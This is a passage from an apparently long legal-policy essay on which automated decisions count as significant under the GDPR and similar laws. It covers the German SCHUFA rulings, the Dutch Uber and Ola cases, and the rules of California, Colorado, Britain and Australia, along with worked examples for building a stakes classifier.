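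Germany's Federal Court of Justice changed this on 21 October 2026 in four parallel cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had given businesses over the previous twelve months. It had sent a single bank probabilities that he would pay ranging from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why they differed. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him more about how it weighted its criteria.

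The Federal Court set that order aside because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had actually affected the man. The judges held that calculating a score is a decision even before SCHUFA transmits it, but that it affects someone significantly only if a third party relies on the score decisively when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Dresden court must now hear the cases again.

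The judges then made reliance much easier to prove. The consumer has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that this company, or an affiliated one, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on it. Banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the judges held that this does not rebut the presumption, because the duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, notes that the judges named six appeal courts, including Stuttgart and Nuremberg, that had asked too much of consumers.

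Under the judgment, the decision takes place when SCHUFA calculates the score, but its seriousness depends on what a bank does later. This makes scores hard to classify when they are calculated. The Dutch data protection authority avoided this problem by considering what a type of decision *could* do to people. Under that approach, a score sent to a bank for a loan application would probably count as serious whatever the bank did with it.

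In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that people can demand a full explanation only after they have been refused the loan or the flat, when the information can only help them limit the damage. Her criticism is partly right. Someone about to apply for a mortgage has good reason to want the explanation first. They can still ask which data SCHUFA stores and have errors corrected, but they might not learn which of the correct entries is lowering their score.

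### The same score at two banks

Suppose SCHUFA gives the same low score to 200 applicants, 100 at an online bank and 100 at a savings bank. The online bank refuses 98 of them, while the savings bank, whose staff phone applicants and read their payslips, refuses 40.

The online bank looks like the lender in OQ's case, which refused almost everyone with a low score. The savings bank looks different because it still lends to most of them. If reliance meant the share of low-scoring applicants a lender refuses, the threshold for "draws strongly" would fall somewhere between 40% and 98%, probably nearer 98%.

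But that share can overstate or understate the score's influence. The online bank might check incomes before it looks at the score, and 90 of the 98 people it refused might have failed that check anyway. The savings bank might ignore the score for small loans but refuse everyone with a low score who asks for more than €20,000. If 40 of its low-scoring applicants wanted that much, the score settled all 40 refusals. The 40% would then measure how many people wanted a large loan rather than how independently the staff decide.

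A better measure is how often the bank would have decided differently if the score had been good. The online bank would have decided differently for only eight people, and the savings bank for all 40 it refused. This measure fits the CJEU's phrase "determining role" more closely, and it reverses the first impression of the two banks. It also suggests measuring reliance separately for each set of decisions a bank makes under the same rule, because an average over all loans would hide the rule for large ones.

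Only the banks can measure this. They could run their automated rules again with a better score, or hide the score from staff in a sample of applications and compare the results. SCHUFA can calculate how different data would have changed someone's score, but not whether they would have received the loan. If it learned the total number of refusals, it would find that 138 of the 200 applicants, or 69%, were refused, which is not the refusal rate at either bank.

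All 138 people could invoke the German presumption if their refusals came soon after the scores, without anyone first estimating these percentages. The presumption would be wrong for the 90 who failed the income check, but SCHUFA would need the online bank's records to show that. It would be correct for the 40 at the savings bank, although SCHUFA might cite the low overall refusal rate against them.

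### What a credit agency could find out

The data used to calculate a score contain almost nothing about how a lender will use the score. In the example, the two groups could have had identical payment histories. A stakes classifier inside the scoring software would therefore need information from outside the calculation.

SCHUFA has some of this information. It knows whether it sent a score and to whom, and since it calculates scores for particular purposes, it should also know roughly what kind of contract is involved. This is enough to identify one group of harmless scores. SCHUFA calculates a "base score", which it says it gives only to the consumer. The Federal Court held that such a score has no significant effect if businesses never receive it, and left the judges in Dresden to check whether they do. Software could use the transmission log to separate base scores from loan scores,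 even though the two may be calculated in very similar ways.

Reliance is much harder to observe. SCHUFA stores data on people's credit activity, so it might notice that no new loan appeared in the months after a bank's request. But the applicant may have found a better offer or decided not to buy the car. It would be more reliable to require lenders to report their decisions, and the rules behind them, as a condition of receiving scores.

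Before October 2026, a German credit agency had little reason to ask its customers for such reports. An answer of 98% would have been evidence against it, while ignorance helped it in court. The presumption makes ignorance a disadvantage, because an agency without data from its customers will struggle to rebut it. This may do more to help detect serious decisions than a precise definition of "draws strongly" would have.

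An agency could also treat every score it sends for a contract as serious instead of estimating reliance. In the example, this would wrongly flag the scores of the 62 people who got their loans and the 90 whom the online bank would have refused anyway. For the duty to explain, these false positives add little work, since the agency has to write an explanation only for people who ask. The prohibition is a greater burden, because every flagged score needs a permitted ground. In Germany, Section 37a now provides one for agencies that meet its conditions.

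German regulators have also made the classification matter less. Their joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz, expects agencies that justify scoring by their legitimate interests to consider the new section's lists of criteria even when Article 22 does not apply. An agency that wrongly classifies a score as harmless may still fail to explain it properly, but it should already have considered many of the same limits on the data it used.

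## Ola and Uber: lost work and lost income

A ride-hailing company can learn much more about the effects of its decisions than a credit agency, which usually doesn't find out what a lender does with its score. The same company offers a driver a ride, sets the fare, collects the passenger's rating, pays the driver and can close the account, so it has records of its decisions and of much that follows from them. If software can recognize serious decisions anywhere, it should be able to do so here. Yet Dutch judges who looked at the same platforms two years apart disagreed about which of these decisions were serious.

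The drivers worked mostly in London for Uber and its competitor Ola. They sued both companies in Amsterdam with the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union. In two of the three cases, drivers wanted data that would help them prove they were employees, including evidence of how closely the software managed them. The third case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

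The drivers all asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the companies' decisions. The appeal judges held that the GDPR grants this only for decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls that reading understandable but prefers a wider one, which the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, the company has to explain how a system works only after a driver shows that it affects them significantly, which is difficult when the driver sees only the rides the app offers.

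### How the two courts classed each decision

The Amsterdam District Court decided the three cases in March 2021. It found that only Ola's automatic pay deductions were both automated and significant. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the appeal court classed five kinds of process as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts for suspected fraud.

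| Decision | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning rides (Uber, Ola) | Drivers had not shown a significant effect | Automated and significant, because it affects how much drivers can earn |
| Setting fares (Uber) | Drivers had not shown a significant effect | Automated and significant, because it affects income |
| Rating drivers (Uber, Ola) | A matter of access to data: Ola had to disclose ratings in anonymized form | Automated and significant, because a low average can cost a driver work |
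| Fraud probability score (Ola) | Profiling: Ola had to disclose the data behind the score | Automated and significant, because suspicion can cost a driver work |
| Pay deductions (Ola) | Automated and significant, because they affected drivers' rights under their contract | The drivers had already won this point |
| Deactivation for suspected fraud (Uber) | Temporary: automatic, but without a lasting effect. Permanent: employees decided | Automated and significant, because drivers lost income and the human review was little more than symbolic |

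Uber's ride-assignment system groups nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and then looks for the best set of matches within it, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The District Court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why this system affected them significantly. It reached the same conclusion about three of Ola's systems, which assigned trips, detected irregularities and built a profile of each driver's earnings. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that these systems had some effect on how drivers behaved, but that the judges did not consider it enough to be significant.

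Pay deductions were different because Ola's software took money from a driver when it classified a ride as invalid. A single deduction might be only a few pounds, while a driver whom the software repeatedly passed over for rides could lose far more. But drivers had a contractual right to payment for completed rides, not to any particular ride. The District Court therefore gave more protection to money drivers had already earned than to their chance of earning more.

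A program could easily apply that distinction because deductions appear in the payment records. A driver's own records won't show a ride that the app offered to someone else, but the platform could find it in the matching logs.

### What persuaded the appeal court

The appeal judges gave more weight to income. Ride assignment and pricing determine what a driver earns, whether or not the driver has a contractual right to a particular ride or fare. The judges assessed the effect by what this type of decision could do to drivers, an approach the Dutch data protection authority later adopted.

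They also took repetition into account. One unfavourable match costs a driver very little, but the software makes such choices about the same driver throughout every working day. This goes further than the European regulators' criterion of duration, because no individual effect has to last.

Two more factors in deactivation were the gravity of the accusation and the risk to a driver's licence. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the rulings, records that Uber told drivers they had engaged in fraud or in activities that might otherwise harm the company, its users or others. An allegation of fraud can put at risk the private hire licence that a London driver needs from the transport authority. Without that licence, a driver cannot work for Uber's competitors either.

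The courts' main disagreement about deactivation was over the human reviewers. Uber had told the District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a team of risk specialists then decided whether to close the account, and that two employees had to agree. The drivers didn't contest this, and in Dutch civil procedure a judge treats an uncontested statement as proven.

The appeal judges examined Uber's privacy statement, in which the company wrote that deactivating users it had identified as fraudulent was an automated decision. They also examined its messages to drivers, which were very general and named no specific conduct. Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before it closed their accounts. The judges concluded from this that the review, by a team in Kraków, Poland, was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". However, they rejected one driver's request.

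The messages are indirect evidence of how Uber's staff reviewed cases, since a reviewer could study a case carefully and still send a standard letter. But only Uber could show what its staff had done, and a letter that named a trip and explained the suspicion would have helped the company considerably.

### The Dutch fine of August 2026

In a separate case, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization, complained to the French data protection authority in 2020 on behalf of 171 French drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the second largest under the GDPR so far.

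Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it detected signs of possible fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour that raised the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement on the case by the French authority CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account could not accept rides or earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that, according to the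 Dutch authority, Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. As Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters, the company makes the following points:

- Its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension.
- Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it did not permanently close those accounts without human review.
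- It never automated decisions to deactivate a driver permanently, including for low ratings.
- Few drivers were affected: in 2021 it deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings.

The third point contradicts the authority's finding. A court could settle the dispute with Uber's internal records, which should show whether an employee opened each file before the account closed. PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed, so the finding may not stand. The company is also still contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, over drivers' data.

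The number of drivers affected, 126, is relevant to the size of the fine, but not to how serious losing work was for each of them. It also shows how rare these decisions are. Uber makes far more ride assignments than permanent deactivations, so a random sample of its automated decisions would probably not include a single permanent deactivation.

Uber's point about brief suspensions is stronger, and it resembles the District Court's reasoning in 2021. The judges were not convinced that a temporary interruption of earnings met the significance test, although PPC Land's report suggests that cutting off someone's earnings meets it "without much argument". Losing access to the app for an hour at a quiet time is a nuisance, but losing it for a week can cause a driver who leases a car to miss a payment.

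The software cannot determine which of these it is causing when it blocks the account, because the length of the suspension depends on how soon an employee looks at the case. Uber could estimate the length from past suspensions, but a typical length of three hours is a poor estimate for a driver who waits three weeks. A more reliable solution would be to restore access automatically after a fixed period unless a person has reviewed the case. A classifier could then use the maximum length, which would be known in advance.

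### Court rulings as training data

Court rulings can be flawed training data for a stakes classifier, even though judges examine the facts, hear both sides and give reasons. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the District Court's judgments of March 2021 would, by the standard of the appeal rulings, miss ride assignment, pricing and the deactivation of drivers for fraud.

Rulings on permanent deactivation were even less consistent. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a separate case that three British drivers and one from Lisbon brought against Uber. In February 2021, the same District Court treated their dismissals as automated decisions and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers. Uber had not appeared in court. In the March case, a few weeks later, Uber did appear and described its risk team. The drivers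 in that case did not contest the description, and the court found that their dismissals were not solely automated.

So a developer who collected all the rulings would find very similar decisions by Uber labeled "automated", then "not automated", then "automated" again. The first two labels mostly reflect which side failed to answer the other, and a classifier couldn't predict that from Uber's software.

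The simplest remedy is to use only the label from the highest court, but few disputes reach an appeal court, so a developer would have hardly any examples left. The remedy would work for Uber's deactivations in the Netherlands, at least until another court rules on them. Courts in other countries may also disagree with the Amsterdam court.

Developers would do better to record why each claim failed. In March 2021, the District Court rejected a claim over permanent loss of access to Uber because employees had supposedly made the decision. It did not hold that the loss was minor. If a developer recorded only "Article 22 does not apply" for this case, the classifier might learn that ending someone's work has low stakes. The data therefore need separate labels for how serious the effect was and how much of the decision the machine made. The seriousness label should be blank if the judges did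 not rule on that question.

In the ruling on ride assignment, the judges said that the drivers had not adequately explained the effect, which is different from finding that it was small. A label such as "not proven" would preserve that distinction. Without access to the matching logs, the drivers could hardly have proved much more.

These changes would remove some of the contradictions, but the courts also disagreed about how much a driver has to show. Both knew that ride assignment influenced drivers' work, but the District Court found that the drivers had not shown the influence was significant. The Court of Appeal accepted that it was, giving weight to income and repetition. More detailed labels cannot resolve this disagreement, because the GDPR does not specify how much lost income is significant or what evidence of the loss is enough.

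A classifier could instead report the disagreement. It might mark permanent deactivation as clearly serious and ride assignment as disputed, and let the deployer decide how to treat disputed cases. A platform that treated them all as serious would have to explain its matching system to drivers who asked, but it could write one explanation for everyone. It would also need one of the grounds that Article 22 permits for automating the decision, which is harder. Uber could argue that it cannot perform its contracts without automatic matching because no human dispatcher could make so many matches within seconds, but it would find it much harder to argue that it needs to automate 126 deactivations a year.

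### What a platform could read from its logs

Software could measure some of the appeal court's factors more easily than others, and the gravity of an accusation is probably the easiest. When Uber blocks an account, its system presumably stores a reason, so it can treat "suspected fraud" differently from "expired insurance document". The platform only has to record the reason accurately. If it recorded every block as "account review", the classifier couldn't distinguish between them.

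The risk that a driver will lose their licence depends partly on the licensing authority. The platform knows where a driver works, whether drivers there need a licence and whether it reports dismissals to the authority, but not what the authority will do with a report. It may not need to know that if the test is what a type of decision could lead to. A rule that flags every fraud allegation the platform sends to a licensing authority would cover the risk without predicting the outcome of any one case.

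The platform has excellent data on what a driver earned, but to calculate lost income it has to estimate what the driver would have earned otherwise. This is fairly simple for a suspension. If a driver normally makes €120 a day and the platform blocks the account for two days, the loss is about €240. That estimate would be too high for a driver who worked for a competitor on those days, and too low for one who also lost a weekly bonus, although the platform could correct for the bonus.

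Income lost through ride assignment is harder to measure. A driver who misses a €15 ride may receive a €12 ride two minutes later, so adding up the missed fares would greatly exaggerate the loss. The platform could rerun its matching software without a driver's rating or fraud score to see which rides the driver would have received. But changing one driver's rides also changes everyone else's, so the platform would have to simulate the whole city. An easier method is to compare the hourly earnings of drivers who were online in the same area at the same time but had different scores. That comparison would be misleading if drivers with high scores also worked differently, for example by accepting more of the rides they were offered.

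### Adding up small losses

The calculation can be simple for fares because the platform can apply an old pricing formula to new trips. Suppose a driver completes 60 trips a week for 46 weeks a year. Under the new pricing software, 40 of the weekly trips each pay €0.90 less than they would have under the old formula, and the other 20 each pay €0.60 more. The driver loses €36 and gains €12, a net loss of €24 a week or €1,104 a year.

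No single fare in this example appears to have a serious effect. A classifier that assessed each decision separately might therefore flag the two-day suspension, which cost the driver €240, but miss the pricing system, which cost the driver more than four times as much.

The classifier also has to count the gains. Another driver might have 20 trips a week that pay €0.90 less and 40 that pay €0.60 more. That driver is €276 a year better off, but adding up only the losses would give a loss of €828.

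An average over all drivers can also hide the problem. If half of them lose €1,104 a year and the other half gain the same amount, the average change is zero. The platform should therefore look at how the results vary between drivers, especially among those who lose most.

WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a collective action against Uber, argues that the company's automated fares and ride assignment violate Article 22. The Dutch foundation behind the action commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to analyze trip data the foundation had obtained through access requests. In Oxera's preliminary estimate, 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data it was 66.7%, with an average loss of £5,337.

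These figures come from a claimant, and drivers whose data reached the foundation may have had more reason to be dissatisfied than others. The effect of Uber's software is also difficult to separate from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. But even losses a fifth as large would exceed the €1,104 in the example. Slightly more than half of the drivers in the Dutch data did not lose income, so a classifier that assessed only the typical driver would have found nothing wrong.

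A platform could keep the measured loss small by comparing each update to its fare formula only with the previous version. Suppose its classifier flags any change that costs a driver more than €500 a year, and the platform cuts the average fare by €0.40 through eight updates of €0.05 each. For a driver with 2,760 trips a year, each update appears to cost €138, so the classifier flags none of them. After the eighth, the driver is €1,104 a year worse off. To detect the full loss, the platform would have to keep the original formula and compare every later version with it.

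## California, Colorado, Britain and Australia: lists and open standards

Lawmakers can avoid some disputes like the one over ride assignment by listing the fields that count, such as lending and housing. Nobody then has to argue about how much a refused loan matters. California and Colorado use lists, as the EU does in its AI Act. Britain and Australia use open standards, which cover any decision with a serious enough effect and leave the details to guidance.

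The four laws also differ in how much of the decision a machine must make before they apply. California's and Britain's laws cover only decisions made without real human involvement. In Colorado and Australia, a score that influences a manager's decision can be enough.

### California: five fields and no human

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), wrote regulations that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology to make a "significant decision" about someone, which means a decision that provides or denies:

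- financial or lending services
- housing
- education enrollment or opportunities
- work or pay, for employees and independent contractors
- healthcare services

Work includes hiring, promotion and dismissal, as well as the assignment of tasks. A decision doesn't need a minimum effect to be significant. A bank that refuses a mortgage and a shop that won't let a customer pay for shoes in instalments are both making significant decisions, because both decisions are about lending.

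The required link between the machine and the outcome is much narrower. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a law firm's summary, quotes a definition that covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to another firm's summary, Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information and have the authority to change the decision. According to the National Law Review, when the regulations apply, people can ask how the business used the technology and can opt out in some situations.

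An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the November 2024 draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency not to stifle the AI industry. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the final text reflects such concerns. The agency narrowed the definition and dropped duties that would have applied to businesses just for profiling people for behavioural advertising.

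The CPPA also removed all references to artificial intelligence, StateScoop reported. One commenter feared that companies would claim their software was AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the definition covers AI whenever it replaces human decision-making. This is convincing because the definition depends on what a program does, not on its name. The agency narrowed the rules more when it dropped tools that advise a person. A landlord who uses software to rank applicants is no longer covered if an employee weighs each score. Applicants gain a human decision if the employee really does weigh the scores, but they have no way to check whether that happens.

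### Colorado: seven fields and many exclusions

Colorado passed SB 24-205, a law on high-stakes AI, in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that businesses had criticized the old law's broad duties to manage risks and assess a system's impact. The new law relies on notices, explanations and consumer rights instead. Its Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, argued that people denied housing or a job by automated technology deserve to know the criteria and be able to correct mistakes (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

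The businesses' objection to the cost was reasonable, since a company had to do this work even if its system never harmed anyone. But an impact assessment makes a deployer write down in advance whom a system could harm, which is useful evidence for a stakes classifier. The new law requires deployers to keep compliance records for three years, but a deployer that has concluded the law does not apply to it will have little to record.

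The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology that a deployer uses "to materially influence a consequential decision" in one of seven fields:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home in Colorado
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- healthcare
- essential government services and public benefits

The decision must relate to someone's access to one of these, or to eligibility, selection or pay. A personalized price or other term also counts if it is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access.

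An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A deployer therefore can't avoid the law just by having an employee read every score. It is less clear whether the law applies when the score made no difference to a particular person, like the loan applicants in the SCHUFA example who would have failed the income check anyway. On a literal reading, the definition does not cover them, because the score did not affect their outcome. But it also mentions "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made", which suggests that changing the procedure may be enough.

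The attorney general could settle this by issuing rules with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators" of material influence, which the law allows. Such rules would help anyone building a classifier, but they are optional. The only rules the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027 concern what deployers tell people after an adverse outcome, and how people can correct data or get a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and lawmakers budgeted $46,190 for this in the first year, or 0.4 of a full-time post.

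Some exclusions, such as spam filters, are simple, but others require the judgment that a list was supposed to avoid. For example, "low-stakes or routine" decisions, including routine scheduling, are excluded unless they materially influence pay, prices or access. Advertising, product recommendations, content moderation and fraud prevention are also excluded.

General chatbots fall outside the law if nobody intends to use them for a consequential decision and their terms of use prohibit it. In the earlier example of the manager who asks an email assistant which two employees to let go, the developer's terms might forbid the request. But the manager clearly intends to use the answer for an employment decision, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Whether the law covers a chatbot can therefore change from one request to the next.

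Two of the seven fields, insurance and healthcare, cover much less than they appear to. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms automatically count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the new law does not apply to healthcare providers and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except when they make employment decisions, so a program that used only the list of fields would misclassify most hospitals. These providers and insurers must still give patients a general notice about advanced technologies, and more detail if software decides who gets financial assistance.

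Colorado's employment field is also narrower than California's. A draft by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) used the definitions of employer and employee in the state's wage law. The final text covers work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". Uber drivers who are independent contractors would probably fall outside it, and Uber could also argue that closing an account for suspected fraud is fraud prevention. California's list includes independent contractors, so a fully automated deactivation would count there.

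### Britain: the old threshold with new consequences

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A significant decision is still one with a legal or similarly significant effect. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, a deployer must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

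Britain changed the rules for decisions that meet the test. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. For other decisions, the deployer must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. EDRi's objection to the EU's Digital Omnibus applies more strongly in Britain, because the European Commission would still require a contract, a law or explicit consent.

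Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (31 March 2026). One is a hospital system that decides how urgently to treat incoming patients. Another is an insurer that infers from social media posts whether someone drives safely and sets the premium accordingly. Using AI to summarize a meeting would rarely count. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, the draft covers decisions that affect people's finances or their access to credit, employment, housing and public services. A deployer could use these fields much like California's list, but they are only examples. The ICO adds that some processing, such as behavioural advertising, can significantly affect children even if it does not significantly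 affect adults.

Britain could also turn its open standard into a list one item at a time. Under Article 22D, a minister can, with Parliament's approval, declare by regulation that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. The minister can specify in the same way what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

A classifier would also need to know who is making the decision. Police decisions count only if their effects are adverse. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not be "entirely automated" if an intelligence officer could have intervened but never did, whereas a bank employee who never intervened would not count as meaningfully involved.

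The ICO has already found that deployers misjudge this part of the test. Many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement (Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). A stakes classifier that relied on the employers' descriptions would have missed many of these tools, even though hiring is one of the most obviously serious fields.

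### Australia: the loosest test and the lightest duty

Australia's new rules, Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9, apply from 10 December 2026. An organization must describe its automated decisions in its privacy policy if three conditions hold:

- It has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
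- The program uses personal information about that person.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) describes a program as "directly" related to a decision if it has a direct connection with making the decision, and "substantially" related if it is a key factor in a human's decision. A spreadsheet meets both conditions if it scores callers to a domestic violence hotline and a person uses the score to decide whom to help first. A spreadsheet that only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth may be directly related to the decision, but not substantially.

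The principles list decisions about statutory benefits, contractual rights and access to a significant service or support as examples of decisions that "may affect" someone's rights or interests, so a deployer still has to judge whether the effect is significant. The OAIC instead presents them as examples of significant effects, which makes the test easier to apply but probably broader. Favourable decisions and failures to decide also count.

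The regulator, the OAIC, announced its final guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the rules may cover software that shortlists job applicants, assesses loans or prioritizes people for disability support. They may also cover a tool that recommends bonuses, even if a manager approves the amounts, but they generally don't cover using AI to draft an email.

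Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), a law firm, warned that such a broad definition would be hard to comply with. Tanvi Mehta Krensel of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs expects the definition to affect most advertisers (*Are we entering a direct marketing prohibition?*, Gray, 2026). But an Australian company that classes a minor decision as significant takes on very little extra burden, because it only has to describe the kinds of decisions it makes and the kinds of data it uses. The new principles give people no right to contest a decision or have a human review it. In doubtful cases a company could add a line to its privacy policy, although a policy that listed everything would be of little use to readers.

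Omissions by an organization are harder to notice. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 government agencies that had legal authority to use automated decision-making. Freedom of information law requires agencies to publish information about how they make decisions, but only 17% (about four) had disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Outside sources suggested that another 9% probably did. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% used it, and a member of the public could not have found out either. Some of those agencies may not have used it.

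### Five decisions under four tests

Suppose that five companies, each large enough for all four laws to apply, make the following decisions:

- A letting agency's software ranks 60 applicants for a flat. An agent interviews the top five and chooses one, without opening the other 55 files.
- A supermarket's scheduling software cuts an employee's week from 30 hours to 18. No manager reviews it.
- A car insurer's software raises a driver's premium because of her social media posts.
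- A gym chain's software refuses a new member because of an old unpaid bill.
- A social media platform's software permanently closes the account of a man who sells furniture through it.

The table shows how the four tests would probably apply. No court has ruled on these cases.

| Decision | California | Colorado | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental ranking | Covered for the 55 whose files nobody opened | Covered for all 60 | Probably covered for the 55 | Probably covered for all 60 |
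| Shift assignment | Covered | Covered, because it reduces pay | Probably covered | Probably covered, unless an exemption for employee records applies |
| Insurance price | Not covered, because insurance is not listed | Listed, but the insurer probably counts as compliant already | Covered | Probably covered |
| Gym refusal | Not covered | Not covered | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |
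| Account ban | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, because it ends a contract | Probably covered, because it affects a contract and income |

All four laws cover the rental ranking, but they don't all cover the same applicants. The agent considered the top five personally, so in California and Britain only the other 55 were subject to a decision made without a human. In Colorado the ranking influenced every outcome, because it determined whom the agent met, so all 59 unsuccessful applicants there should get an explanation within 30 days.

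For 55 applicants, the decision was that nobody would consider them. The letting agency might argue that the only decision was who got the flat, and that a person made it. The ICO warns against this mistake, because a deployer that misidentifies the decision will look for human involvement at the wrong point. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* reports that the ICO proposes a broad meaning of "decision", which makes it more likely that excluding the 55 applicants would count as one in Britain.

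California covers the shift assignment because its list includes the assignment of work. In Colorado, the case depends on the employee's pay. Losing 12 hours a week at $16 an hour costs her $192, so the software materially influences her pay. If it had moved the same 30 hours from mornings to evenings, this would probably be routine scheduling, even for a parent with no evening childcare. Under the British test, the parent could argue that the new hours have a significant effect because she may lose her job. The scheduling software has a record of the hours it cut, but it has no information about her child unless she has provided it.

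California's and Colorado's lists differ most clearly on the insurance price. The CPPA's earlier draft included insurance, but the final regulations do not. Colorado's list includes insurance pricing, but the state leaves most of the supervision to its separate insurance law. In Britain, the case closely resembles the ICO's example. Australia's guidance covers different prices for significant goods or services, and insurance is significant to a driver who needs a car for work.

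Price differences for ordinary goods are harder to judge under an open standard. In one of the OAIC's fictional cases, an online shop charges a freelance artist $100 for a book because he lives in a wealthy postcode. His friend in a country town pays $35. The regulator asked whether a price difference of 5%, 20% or more should count as significant. A percentage alone would be a poor test. The artist pays 186% more than his friend, but this costs him only $65. A tenant who pays 5% extra on a rent of $2,000 a month loses $1,200 a year. The question doesn't arise for books in California or Colorado, because books are not on either state's list.

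The gym refusal is minor for most people, but it could be serious for someone with a disability who needs the only accessible pool in town. That person could argue this under the open standards, but not under the two lists, which don't take personal circumstances into account. The gym's software probably won't know about the disability unless the application form asks, so in practice it might miss the case under any of the four laws.

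An open standard can be as rigid as a list when part of it is formal. Under the British test, any legal effect counts, however small, and closing an account has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The test therefore covers the account ban on the furniture seller, who may lose his income, but on the same reading it also covers software that mistakenly cancels someone's £4 magazine subscription. It would also cover the gym's decision if the gym had cancelled an existing membership instead of refusing a new one.

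Neither American list covers the seller, because he lost access to customers, which is not one of the listed fields. Colorado also excludes content moderation. The lists would not have covered the Austrian household that lost an electricity contract because of a credit score, since neither includes private energy supply.

### Are lists easier for software?

Lists are clearly easier to apply than open standards when identifying the subject of a decision. A company knows whether it sells mortgages or gym memberships, and two lawyers would nearly always label its products the same way. A monitor that reads individual requests could also recognize most questions about rent or hiring. By contrast, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, had to ask the public what counts as a "significant service", and suggested options including banking, telecommunications and utilities.

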